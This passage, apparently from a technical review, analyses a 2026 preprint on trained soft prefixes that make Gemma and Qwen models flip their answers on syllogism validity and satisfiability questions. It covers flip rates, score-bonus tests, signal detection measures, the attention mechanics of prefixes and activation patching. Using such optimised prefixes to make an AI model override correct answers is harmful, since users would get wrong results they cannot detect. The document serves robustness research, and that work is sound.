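The intervals are wide. For Gemma's satisfiability questions with matched wording, the flip rate is 40.9%, with an interval from 13.6% to 70.0%. Even the narrowest interval in the main results, for Qwen3.6's satisfiability questions in new wording, runs from 79.9% to 97.9%. One of Qwen3-8B's validity figures is based on only five forms, because the model got every random-string version of the sixth wrong at the start.

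Even these intervals understate how much results could vary in another experiment, because the bootstrap varies the test forms and the trained prefixes but keeps the training forms fixed. Gemma's validity rate of 60.9% has an interval from 43.2% to 78.1%, and all four repeated splits gave rates above that interval. Percentages from the original split are therefore rough, and differences of ten or even twenty points between conditions deserve little weight. The gap between learned and random prefixes is more reliable because it appeared in every split.

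These results are for models that have to answer without reasoning first, so the rates don't show how often a model would change its answer after working through the syllogism. Reasoning can change judgments on these questions. *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested which logic language models follow, using arguments that depend on whether terms may be empty. Larger models leaned more towards modern logic, which allows empty terms, and reasoning before answering sped up that shift.

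Some of the flips may also reflect a change of convention about empty terms. Nine of the 24 valid forms are valid only if every term has members, so a prefix that made a model allow empty terms would change the answer on those nine. The model would then be reasoning correctly under a different convention, though still against Chen's instructions. The same holds for nine of the 24 unsatisfiable forms. But nine of 24 is 37.5%, and the average flip rate over the four splits is higher than that for both models in both directions. Gemma's average on satisfiability is only modestly higher, at 48.6%. The other three averages are between 79% and 95%, so a change of convention could explain less than half of those flips.

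The evidence also comes from a single preprint by one author. Chen plans to release the code, the trained prefixes and the score for every question. The prefixes and scores would let others check the split that gave Gemma's odd result. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no revised version, public code or independent replication.

The nearest later work is *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), by Chen, Li and colleagues, a separate group based mainly at Peking University. They searched for short sequences of real tokens that make models answer mathematical word problems incorrectly. Five such tokens lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on GSM8K from 40.7% to 25.3%. This supports the general point that a short optimised prefix can override correct answers, in another subject and with a model that writes out its reasoning. But Chen and colleagues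 optimised a new prefix for each problem, so their result is not evidence about whether one prefix can change answers to questions it was never trained on.

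## A change of logic or a preference for one answer

Three different effects could produce flip rates as high as Chen's. A prefix might make the model favour one output symbol, such as the letter B, whatever it stands for. It might create an answer preference, making the model favour one meaning, such as "invalid", whatever the question. Or it might alter the reasoning itself, for instance by making the model generate counterexamples too readily, and such a change should carry over to other questions that need the same reasoning. Chen tests all three explanations and concludes that an answer preference is the main effect.

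### Letters and meanings

Because Chen randomises what A and B stand for, a prefix that made the model always choose B would flip about half of the targeted answers and damage about half of the others. Qwen3.6's prefixes flipped at least 72% of the targeted answers in the main conditions and damaged less than 2% of the rest, so they can't be forcing a letter. The prefixes also come before the part of the prompt that explains the letters. To give the target answer so consistently, the model must still use that explanation to pick the matching letter.

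A weaker preference for one letter could still be part of the effect in Qwen3-8B, whose prefixes damaged between 8% and 18% of the other class. If a prefix made the model slightly more likely to answer A, some of these errors would occur on questions where A stands for the source answer. Splitting the errors by letter would show whether they did.

Gemma's main validity results come from the other format, in which 0 always means "invalid". The tests with randomised letters provide no evidence about that format, but tests on a second task do.

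### Adding two points to a score

An answer preference needs no prefix at all. Chen takes Qwen3.6's scores for questions without a prefix, adds a fixed bonus to the score of the target answer and checks which answers change. With invented margins and a bonus of 2, the calculation looks like this:

| Example | Margin before | Margin after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | −0.6 | +1.4 | Answer changes |
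| Targeted | −1.5 | +0.5 | Answer changes |
| Targeted | −2.8 | −0.8 | Answer stays correct |
| Other class | +1.2 | +3.2 | Answer stays correct |

The bonus changes two of the three targeted answers, although it does not depend on the content of the arguments. It cannot do any damage here, because it only makes the other class's answers more secure.

On Qwen3.6's real scores, a bonus of 2 flipped 75.0% of the unsatisfiable examples and 78.3% of the valid ones, with no damage. The learned prefixes had similar flip rates.

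Chen's other bonus sizes show how small Qwen3.6's margins were on these answers. A bonus of 1 flipped about 17% in each direction, so roughly six in ten of the targeted margins lay between −1 and −2. A bonus of 4 flipped every unsatisfiable example, and a bonus of 8 flipped every valid one. If the scores are natural logarithms of probabilities, a margin of −2 makes the correct answer about 7.4 times as likely as the wrong one. The model would then usually give the correct answer, but a fairly mild preference for the wrong one is enough to change that.

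The bonus test shows only that a uniform preference could produce these rates. A prefix might also reach the same flip rate by moving some margins a lot and others hardly at all.

### Transfer between validity and satisfiability

Chen next applies prefixes trained on one task to the other. If a prefix changed reasoning that both tasks use, its effect should carry over. A preference for "invalid" should mostly disappear, because a satisfiability question doesn't offer that answer.

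Little of the effect carried over to the other task. In Qwen3.6, prefixes produced the corresponding change there at most 12.1% of the time with letters and 11.8% with digits. For Gemma, Chen tested only prefixes trained on validity. The table shows how they affected satisfiability answers that Gemma had originally got right.

| Training direction | Weight λ | Satisfiable items called unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable items called satisfiable |
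|---|---|---|---|
| Valid to invalid | 1 | 1.4% | 8.7% |
| Valid to invalid | 2 | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Invalid to valid | 1 | 42.1% | 0.3% |
| Invalid to valid | 2 | 47.9% | 0.0% |

These figures also make it unlikely that the prefix simply makes Gemma output a fixed digit. Training the prefix to change "valid" to "invalid" rewards the digit 0, which means "unsatisfiable" in the second task. A prefix that forced 0 would have changed the answer to "unsatisfiable" on most satisfiable items, but only 1.4% changed that way.

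The 42.1% is harder to interpret. Chen pairs "valid" with "satisfiable" and "invalid" with "unsatisfiable", so a prefix trained towards "valid" should make Gemma answer "satisfiable" more often. Gemma answered it less often, and Chen counts the result as damage rather than transfer. But "invalid" and "satisfiable" also make a natural pair, because both depend on finding a possible situation, either a counterexample or one in which all the statements are true. A prefix that made Gemma less likely to find such situations would push it towards both "valid" and "unsatisfiable", which is the pattern in the third row.

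The rest of the table does little to support this reading. Raising λ from 1 to 2 cut the prefixes' flip rate on their own task from 18.2% to 6.5%, yet the supposed transfer rose slightly. If one change in reasoning caused both effects, both should have weakened. Prefixes trained in the opposite direction had a much stronger effect on validity, but flipped the model's answer to "satisfiable" on only 8.7% of unsatisfiable items. The supposed transfer seems more likely to be a side effect of putting unfamiliar vectors in a prompt they were not trained on, though checking this would require testing a matched random prefix on the same questions.

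Poor transfer is also consistent with a logical change confined to one task. For example, a prefix might make a model too strict in judging whether a conclusion is valid, without necessarily affecting how it judges whether three statements are compatible.

### The reverse directions

Chen also trained prefixes in the reverse directions, from the common answer to the rare one. Qwen3-8B was not part of this test.

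| Model | Direction | Format | Learned prefixes | Random prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | Invalid to valid | A/B | 31.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.6 | Invalid to valid | 1/0 | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | Satisfiable to unsatisfiable | A/B | 32.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | Satisfiable to unsatisfiable | 1/0 | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Invalid to valid, λ = 1 | 1/0 | 18.2% | 3.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Invalid to valid, λ = 2 | 1/0 | 6.5% | 3.4% |
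| Gemma 4 31B | Satisfiable to unsatisfiable | A/B | 7.9% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Satisfiable to unsatisfiable | 1/0 | 10.0% | 2.2% |

The learned prefixes beat the random ones in every row, so training can push a model towards either answer. But the rates are far below those in the main directions. This could mean that "invalid" and "satisfiable" are harder to change, or that the models have a built-in bias towards these answers which a prefix only needs to strengthen.

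The loss offers a less interesting explanation. If training samples the two classes in proportion to their size, the loss barely favours a flip in the reverse directions at λ = 1 and doesn't favour one at λ = 2. Gemma's results fit this explanation, since the higher weight brought its flip rate down to within about three points of the rate for random prefixes.

The loss can't explain all the results in the table, because Qwen3.6 changed far more answers than Gemma even though both were trained with nearly the same loss. It is unclear how much of the asymmetry between directions comes from the models rather than the loss. Training reverse prefixes with Chen's simpler objective, which has no preservation term, would help separate the two causes.

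Where the reverse prefixes worked, they also seem to have made Gemma prefer one answer. With prefixes trained towards "valid" at λ = 1, Gemma called 32.9% of all the arguments valid, while its accuracy on the test forms implies about 19% without a prefix. Nearly all of the increase came from the 18.2% of invalid arguments for which its answer flipped to "valid", so Gemma cannot have lost many of its correct "valid" answers.

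### How evenly the margins move

Flip rates record only whether a margin crosses zero. To see how far each one moves, Chen fits simple formulas, called score models, that predict an example's margin under a prefix from its margin without one. With M₀ for the original margin and M for the margin under the prefix, three of them are:

One shift: M = M₀ + b

Two shifts: M = M₀ + b_S for targeted examples, and M₀ + b_C for the other class

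Affine by class: M = a_S × M₀ + b_S for targeted examples, and a_C × M₀ + b_C for the other class

The one-shift model describes a pure preference for one answer, which has the same effect as the score bonus. The two-shift model allows a different shift for each class. The affine model also gives each class a slope, so the size of the change can depend on an example's starting value. A slope of 1 preserves the original differences between examples in that class, and a slope of 0 removes them.

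Chen fits each model separately for all 384 prefixes, using the development forms, and then applies it unchanged to the test forms. One measure of success is flip agreement, the share of targeted examples for which the model correctly predicts whether the answer flips. The other is R², which compares the prediction errors with the spread of the actual margins:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

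An R² of 1 means perfect prediction. At 0, the model does no better than guessing the average margin every time, and below 0 it does worse. The two measures can disagree completely, as these invented margins show for a fitted shift of 3:

| Original margin | Predicted margin | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| −1.5 | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| −2.8 | +0.2 | +0.7 |

All three answers flip, as predicted, so flip agreement is 100%. But the squared errors add up to 4.41, while the squared distances from the average add up to 1.26, so R² is −2.5.

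Chen's results cover two tasks and two answer formats for each model, which makes four conditions. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest of the four condition medians, and each median is over that condition's 32 prefixes.

| Measure | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², one shift | 0.80 to 0.84 | −3.62 to −0.07 | −12.24 to −5.95 |
| R², two shifts | 0.82 to 0.85 | −0.39 to 0.40 | −4.10 to −1.31 |
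| R², affine by class | 0.82 to 0.87 | 0.55 to 0.76 | 0.20 to 0.41 |
| R², affine by class, targeted examples only | 0.38 to 0.67 | −0.18 to 0.13 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Flip agreement, affine by class | 90% to 98% | 80% to 85% | 58% to 90% |

For Gemma, a single number per prefix predicts most of the variation in the margins, and the extra parameters add little. The same approach predicts the margins very poorly for both Qwen models. Adding class and original margin to the formula improves the predictions, but mostly because the two classes differ. Within the targeted examples, R² is close to zero, so an example's original margin is almost no help in predicting its final margin. More flexible curves did no better on these examples, so the poor fit isn't due to using a straight line.

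Chen stresses that the score models often predict which of Qwen's answers will flip, but this is not very impressive because most of them do. On matched wording, Qwen3.6's prefixes flipped 75% to 85% of the targeted answers on average, so always predicting a flip would have been right about as often as the affine model. Gemma's flip rates on the original split were mostly between 40% and 61%, which makes agreement above 90% impressive there.

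A weak prefix effect might also explain some of Gemma's high R², though the repeated splits are evidence against this. If a prefix left every margin unchanged, the one-shift model would predict them all perfectly, and Gemma's prefixes did flip fewer answers on the original split. On the repeated splits, however, its validity prefixes flipped over 90% of the targeted answers, and the overall R² was still between 0.78 and 0.86.

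Those splits weaken the comparison within targeted examples. For satisfiability, Gemma's R² was still higher, at 0.47 to 0.64 against −0.17 to 0.05 for Qwen3.6. For validity, the ranges overlap, at −0.14 to 0.39 for Gemma and −0.36 to 0.19 for Qwen3.6. The results therefore support only the claim that Gemma's margins as a whole follow a simple formula more closely. Chen calls Gemma's vulnerability more "globally structured", but this describes the scores and doesn't show that the models reason differently. The two models also had different prompts and different sets of eligible questions.

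In Qwen3-8B's validity conditions, 42% to 46% of the variation that the formulas left unexplained after the two shifts was associated with which of the six targeted logical forms a question had, compared with 3% to 16% for Gemma. A prefix may therefore affect some forms of argument more than others. That would be the most direct sign of an effect on logic, but six forms are too few to show which feature of an argument matters.

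### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory is a standard way for psychologists to separate a preference for one answer from a failure to tell cases apart. It assumes that each argument gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is valid, and that the observer says "valid" when this evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence for valid arguments and the average for invalid ones, relative to how much the evidence varies within each group. Response bias is the position of the criterion.

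Both can be calculated from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of valid arguments called valid, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of invalid arguments called valid. If the evidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(90%) = 1.28.

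A model that answers "valid" for 90% of valid arguments and 10% of invalid ones has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. If its criterion moves up by 1.28 while the evidence stays the same, the hit rate falls to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 0.5%. By Chen's measures, this is a flip rate of 44% with no damage, although the model distinguishes valid from invalid arguments exactly as well as before.

The one-shift score model has the same structure. Moving every margin equally shifts the criterion without changing the distance between the two classes, while moving the classes by different amounts changes that distance. Adding the second shift barely improves the score model for Gemma, so its prefixes come close to pure response bias. The improvement is large for the Qwen models, which suggests that their prefixes also change how well the scores separate the classes.

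Qwen3-8B's answers suggest the same conclusion. Its validity prefixes also made it call up to 18% of the invalid arguments valid. A stricter criterion can only reduce the number of arguments called valid, so the new false alarms must have another cause, possibly lost sensitivity or the pull towards a letter described above.

For the other two models, the answers alone can't distinguish a change of logic from a preference for one answer, because d′ has no finite value when false alarms fall to zero. The models' scores could do so through the AUC, which here is the chance that the scores favour "invalid" more strongly for a randomly chosen invalid argument than for a randomly chosen valid one. If a prefix left the AUC unchanged, the model would still be ranking arguments as well as before, even while calling them all invalid. Anyone could calculate the AUC from the scores that Chen plans to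 release.

### The dispute over belief bias

Researchers who study human reasoning have disagreed over the same question. People are more likely to accept an argument as valid when they believe its conclusion, a tendency known as belief bias. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the results of a classic experiment by Evans and colleagues. When the conclusions were believable, participants accepted 92% of both the valid and the invalid arguments. When the conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. For decades, the explanation in most theories was that people reason better about conclusions they doubt.

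That inference relied on subtracting one acceptance rate from the other, which can mislead. If sensitivity (d′) is 1 for both kinds of conclusion, people with a neutral criterion accept 69% of valid and 31% of invalid arguments, a gap of 38 points. If believable conclusions lower the criterion by 1, the rates become 93% and 69%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points even though sensitivity hasn't changed.

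Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that belief bias is only a response bias of this kind. Klauer and Kellen replied that it is more than that, and disputed the statistical model behind the claim. Trippas and colleagues, including Dube and Kellen, later pooled 22 studies with 993 participants. They found almost the same sensitivity for believable and unbelievable conclusions overall, but also signs that the effect depends on a person's reasoning ability. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) used a two-step version of the theory in *Belief bias is response bias* and concluded that the bias is in responses. An earlier experiment, summarised in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, had found that beliefs also affected accuracy under conditions such as higher cognitive ability, complex syllogisms and unlimited time.

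An average can therefore look like pure response bias even when some people or problems show effects beyond it. Chen's three models may differ in a similar way.

### Signal detection in language models

Recent work has applied the distinction to language models on other tasks. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether using a given tool was wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family, but the criterion did not follow this pattern. Two releases of the same 24-billion-weight Mistral model had criteria on opposite sides of neutral.

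They also moved the criterion on purpose by adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, and then trained copies of four models to imitate the altered versions. The copies became more ready to act, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. On benchmarks with a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's score worked as well as the added vector in 19 of 20 comparisons. Chen's bonus of 2 is the same kind of operation.

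Other interventions have changed sensitivity as well as the criterion. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that attempts to shift language models' response bias moved mainly the criterion, but also changed d′ by 0.14 on average. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, shifts only the criterion. In 168,000 answers to factual questions from three models, raising the temperature moved the criterion but also increased the AUC by 0.07 to 0.15, partly because the models then wrote different answers. Continuation scoring avoids that complication. Cacioli also found that the evidence for correct and incorrect answers had unequal spreads in every condition, so the simple formula for d′ may not suit language models.

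The tool study includes a test that the syllogism study lacks. Dong, Hu and colleagues reversed the question, asking for instance whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. For four of the 16 models, most of the apparent caution was a bias toward the word "no". The other 12 were still cautious after the researchers subtracted this bias.

Chen's random letters separate the symbol from its meaning, but every validity prompt still contains the word "invalid", and a prefix could just make the model favour that word. A reversed prompt could avoid the word by asking whether a counterexample exists, so that "yes" means invalid. If prefixes trained towards "invalid" made a model answer "yes" more often, they would have changed how it evaluates the arguments, not just how strongly it favours a word.

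## What the prefix does inside the network

In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, only the attention layers move information between positions. A prefix can therefore influence the answer only through attention, and the way attention is computed limits what the prefix can do.

### One attention head

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it compares that position's query with the key of each token up to that point and converts the result into a positive number:

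e_j = exp(query · key_j / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. If Z is the sum of these numbers, token j has the attention weight e_j / Z, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

o = Σ (e_j / Z) v_j

A prefix adds its own keys and values. Call its positive numbers f₁, …, fₘ, their sum F, and its values u₁, …, uₘ. The numbers for the prompt's own tokens stay the same, but the total grows from Z to Z + F. The prefix's share of the attention is α = F / (Z + F), and the output becomes

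o′ = (Σ e_j v_j + Σ f_l u_l) / (Z + F) = (1 − α) o + α u

where u = Σ (f_l / F) u_l is the weighted average of the prefix's values. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, use this decomposition to show that a prefix scales down the head's old output and adds a push of its own.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens with e₁ = 3 and e₂ = 1, and their values are the single numbers +2 and −2. A one-vector prefix adds f = 4 and the value −3.

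| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on prefix | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without prefix | 0.75 | 0.25 | – | +1.0 |
| With prefix | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.50 | −1.0 |

The output changes sign, but the first token still has three times the weight of the second. A prefix can't change that ratio within this layer, because it doesn't change e₁ or e₂.

In a left-to-right model, prefix positions can't attend to the question that follows them, so the prefix's keys and values are the same for every question at every layer. The question still affects α and the mix u, because both depend on the query at the position being updated. For example, if a different query made f 1 instead of 4 and left e₁ and e₂ the same, α would be 0.2 and the output +0.2, so the same prefix would no longer change the sign.

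A prefix of eight vectors also gives each head only eight values to mix, which limits the directions in which the prefix can push the head's output. Petrov and colleagues found that the split of attention among a trained prefix's vectors hardly varied from one input to another, so the push had a nearly constant direction.

### Shallow and deep networks

Petrov and colleagues tested the effects of this restriction in very small transformers. They trained a model with one layer and one head to sort digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. After they retrained all its weights for descending order, it succeeded 85% of the time. When they trained only a prefix instead, it never succeeded. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that order.

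Prefixes worked much better when the model already had the necessary skill. Another one-layer model learned four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Its input didn't indicate which task to do, so it got each one right about a quarter of the time. A single trained vector raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model, a prefix combined two learned skills, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred. LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights, reached 92% on the counting task with the same number of trained parameters as the prefix.

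Answering "invalid" to every syllogism requires no new skill of this kind. A prefix that only pushes the model towards an answer it can already give is well within the limits these experiments found.

In deeper networks, a prefix can change the attention pattern indirectly, by shifting the states in one layer from which the next layer computes queries and keys. Suppose the state at each position is one number, and the next layer's score for two positions is the product of their states. The current position starts with state 1, and two earlier tokens start with states 1 and 0. If the previous layer gives α = 0.5 and u = −2 at all three positions, each state t becomes 0.5t − 1.

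| | Current position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Relative attention to tokens 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without prefix | 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% and 27% |
| With prefix | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 44% and 56% |

The current position now attends more to the second token, although the prefix shifted every position identically. Petrov and colleagues derive the general form of this effect and show that it is more limited than fine-tuning, which can change how the next layer's attention depends jointly on any pair of tokens.

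The 2023 workshop abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called soft prompts and prefix-tuning "strictly" less expressive than full fine-tuning, but the 2024 revision says only "potentially". The authors acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems, so it is unclear how far these limits apply to large models.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, arguing that fixed attention patterns are not what limits prefixes in large models. Co-author Brian K. Chen also wrote the syllogism study. The team trained prefixes at every layer of two language models and found that the final layer's attention pattern changed significantly, even after they excluded attention to the prefix itself. But they inspected only one example from each of two datasets.

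As further evidence, Wang and colleagues measured how similar a model's internal states are with and without a prefix, where 1 means no difference. In the eighteenth layer of a small Qwen model, the similarity was 0.88 with 16 vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. They treat this measure as a close approximation of the change in attention. But the push αu alters the states even when attention within the prompt stays the same, so these figures can't separate the two effects.

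Instead, Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to competition for attention between the prefix and the prompt. When α is large, the head passes on less of the prompt's content, and when α is small, the prefix has little influence. If every token had the same e_j, eight prefix vectors before a 300-token prompt would receive 2.6% of the attention. To receive about half, each would need an e_j roughly 40 times as large as an ordinary token's. A short prefix can dominate a head only if training produces keys that match the queries unusually well.

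Wang and colleagues' training settings may partly explain the weak performance of prefix-tuning that they set out to study. On a six-option test of reasoning about dates, prefix-tuning reached 21.3% accuracy with a Llama 2 model, against 67.4% for LoRA. They trained for 4,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002. If they used that rate for the prefixes too, the optimiser could move each number in the prefix by only about 0.08 in total, compared with about 1 in Chen's much shorter runs.

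### Qwen3.6's other layers

The decomposition above applies only to Qwen3.6's gated attention layers, which make up ten of its 40 layers. According to Qwen's model card, each one follows three Gated DeltaNet layers. The gate rescales each head's output after the averaging step, so the decomposition still holds for the output before gating.

A DeltaNet layer doesn't compare each token with all the earlier ones. It maintains a matrix of fixed size, which it updates at every token:

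new matrix = old matrix × G + B

G determines how much of the old content fades or gets overwritten, and B is the new entry. Both depend on the current token. The layer multiplies the matrix by the query to obtain its output. Without a prefix, the matrix is zero at the start of the prompt. With one, it already contains some matrix S_P, and after n prompt tokens the output is

o′ = o + (S_P × G₁ × … × Gₙ) × query

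This leaves out a normalisation step and a short convolution that blends neighbouring tokens. The prefix still adds a push, but there is no factor (1 − α), so the prompt's own contribution doesn't shrink. The question now affects the push in a different way, because its tokens can weaken or overwrite what the prefix stored in the matrix.

Wang and colleagues propose a method with a similar additive form. They move the prefix out of the attention average and add its contribution separately. Their method raised accuracy by 29.4 percentage points on average over ordinary prefix-tuning. But they also replaced the prefix with a large trainable matrix, so removing the competition for attention may account for only part of the gain.

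Qwen3.6's layout also means the fixed ratio between tokens never applies in its simple form. Three DeltaNet layers come before the first attention layer, so the prefix has already changed the prompt's internal states by the time the model computes any attention weights.

### From a push to an answer preference

If a single head determined the answer, its output would translate directly into a formula for the answer margin. Let c be the margin that the prefix's push u would produce on its own. Then

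M = (1 − α) M₀ + αc

With α = 0.25 and c = +12, a margin of −2 becomes +1.5, so the answer changes. A margin of −5 becomes −0.75, so the answer does not change. A margin of +3, from the class of questions whose correct answer is already the target, becomes +5.25. If α and c are about the same for all questions, the prefix creates a general answer preference, and the margins follow a straight line like those in Chen's score models.

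This predicts a general preference only for a very shallow network. In a deep one, small differences in α can grow from layer to layer, and the prefix can change which tokens later layers attend to. The theory therefore allows a prefix to affect some arguments much more than others, as seems to happen in the Qwen models. The theory also doesn't explain why the preference is for "invalid" rather than "valid". That direction comes from the training loss, which would favour a general preference even if prefixes had no limits.

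In an extreme case, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports training a prefix on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. The model did barely better than always giving the most common label, and the prefix appeared to have learned only to produce that label. In Chen's main directions, the target is also the more common answer, so a prefix could learn to favour it without using anything the model has learned about logic.

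Another theory treats a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained network as a Bayesian predictor that assigns probabilities to the tasks in its training data. A prompt changes these probabilities, but some tasks require changes to the model's own parameters.

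For a syllogism, such a predictor might give 95% weight to judging the argument properly and 5% to answering "invalid" every time. If proper judgment gives "invalid" a probability of 5% for a particular valid argument, the overall probability of "invalid" is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1, or about 10%. A prefix that raised the weight on always answering "invalid" to 60% would raise that probability to 62%. The answer would change even though the model's way of judging arguments had not. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that Chen's prefixes work this way.

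### Margin shifts and shuffled prefixes

Chen compared four kinds of prefix by how far they moved the answer margin at the final layer. High-flip prefixes are those that changed at least 75% of targeted development answers and preserved at least 75% of the others. All-target prefixes were trained with the simpler objective, which has no preservation term. Shuffled prefixes contain the same vectors as the high-flip ones in random order, and random prefixes are untrained vectors of the same size.

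| Model | High-flip | All-target | Shuffled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 13.58 | 16.41 | 4.04 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.43 | 22.40 | 16.86 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 18.28 | 20.94 | 1.34 | 0.21 |

The random prefixes barely move the margin, which matches their low flip rates. The all-target prefixes produce the largest shifts, but only by 15% to 21%, which fits the earlier calculation that the preservation term does little to oppose a general preference. The two groups don't cover the same number of conditions in the Qwen models, so this comparison is rough.

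The shifts are surprisingly large, given that a bonus of 8 was enough to flip every targeted answer in Qwen3.6 and Chen's loss is lowest at a margin of about +2.4. The prefixes may have overshot, or the activation analysis may measure scores on a different scale from continuation scoring. Gemma's results suggest the scales differ, because the two-shift score model left unexplained variation with a standard deviation of only 0.09 to 0.16. The numbers are best used to compare prefixes within one model.

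Shuffling the prefix vectors preserved 87% of the shift in Qwen3-8B, 30% in Qwen3.6 and 7% in Gemma. Order would make no difference in a single attention layer without position information, because a weighted average is the same in any order. It matters in a real model partly because the model encodes positions, and partly because each prefix vector can attend to those before it, so moving a vector changes its keys and values in every later layer.

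DeltaNet layers are also sensitive to order, since later tokens can overwrite earlier ones. Yet Qwen3.6, which is mostly DeltaNet layers, kept more of the effect than Gemma did, so layer type alone doesn't explain the differences.

Gemma's result also shows that a uniform effect on the answers can have a complicated cause. The simple score models fit Gemma's margins most closely, but its prefixes depended most on the exact order of their vectors. Qwen3-8B's prefixes, by contrast, still worked when their vectors were shuffled, but the simple score models predicted its margins poorly.

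Chen also measured how far each prefix moved the internal state at the last token before the answer. This distance is a poor predictor of the effect on the margin. In Qwen3.6, the all-target prefixes moved the state less than the high-flip ones (0.30 against 0.38) but shifted the margin more. In Gemma, the high-flip prefixes moved it by only 0.05. The effect can depend more on whether the state moves in the direction that separates the two answers than on how far it moves.

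### Activation patching

Activation patching tests where a change inside a network matters by replacing part of the internal state and measuring the result. Chen runs the same question with and without a prefix, then copies each prompt token's state after one chosen layer from the run without the prefix to the same token in the run with it. Chen doesn't replace the states at the prefix's own positions.

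The measure of success is the restoration R, which is unrelated to the R² of the score models:

R = (M_prefixed − M_patched) / (M_prefixed − M_unprefixed)

R is the fraction of the shift that patching removes, so the same R can leave the answer correct or wrong. If the margin is −2 without the prefix, +3 with it and −1 after patching, R is 0.8 and the answer is correct again. If the margin were −1 without the prefix and +9 with it, an R of 0.8 would leave it at +1, and the answer would still be wrong.

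Chen patches three sets of tokens: the syllogism's own statements, the last token before the answer, and the whole prompt. These are the results for the latest layer tested before the final one:

| Model | Patched layer | Whole prompt | Last token | Syllogism only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 35 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 of 36 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 of 60 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

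Restoring the whole prompt removes between 74% and 82% of the prefix's effect, while restoring only the syllogism removes almost none. A patch this late in the network can't establish that the prefix acts on the rest of the prompt rather than on the logic.

By the late layers, the model may already have moved the information it needs from the syllogism to later tokens, such as the answer instructions. Restoring the syllogism's states would then have no effect, even if the prefix had disrupted the processing of the premises much earlier. Patches in early layers could reveal such a disruption. Chen also tested early and middle layers, but the paper gives restoration figures only for the late ones. The rest are left for the planned data release.

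The high figure for the whole prompt is also less informative than it looks, because the patch undoes everything the prefix has done to the prompt up to that layer and so should remove most of its effect. The 18% to 26% that remains is more interesting. Only the prefix's own positions still differ from the original run, so the remaining effect must come from the last few layers using those positions directly.

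The weak result for the last token in Qwen3.6 and Gemma is harder to explain. The last layers seem to rebuild the shift from other parts of the prompt. One possible source is the line that explains what the answer symbols mean, because the model needs it to choose a letter or digit. Chen did not patch that line separately.

For Gemma's validity questions, the cause may simply be that the patch changed the wrong position. Chen scores the continuations "Answer: 1" and "Answer: 0" there, so the model predicts the digit after the word "Answer", but the patch replaces the last token before that word. If the patching experiment used the same scoring, this mismatch could also explain why the prefixes appeared to move Gemma's internal state so little.

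The experiment has other limits. Chen patched only 36 to 48 selected cases per model, all with flipped answers. The copied states also come from slightly different positions in the sequence, because a prefix of eight vectors moves every prompt token eight places to the right. Chen concludes only that restoring the prompt can interrupt the change, and doesn't claim to have found a specific set of components that carries out the logical inference (a reasoning circuit).

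Finding such a circuit would require patching individual heads and layers, and showing that they also matter when the model answers correctly. Chen notes that Kim, Valentino and Freitas did this kind of work on syllogisms. They identified a mechanism that suppresses the middle term, the one that appears in both premises but not in the conclusion, and tested its causal role. Repeating their tests with a prefix would show whether the mechanism still operates when the answer is wrong.

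### Reading the correct answer from internal states

A model might still represent the correct answer internally while giving the wrong one. Petrov and colleagues think the attention layer in their four-task model probably works out all four answers in parallel, and that the prefix only influences which one the later layers select. If large models handled syllogisms the same way, a prefix could make the model answer "invalid" without erasing the evidence for "valid".

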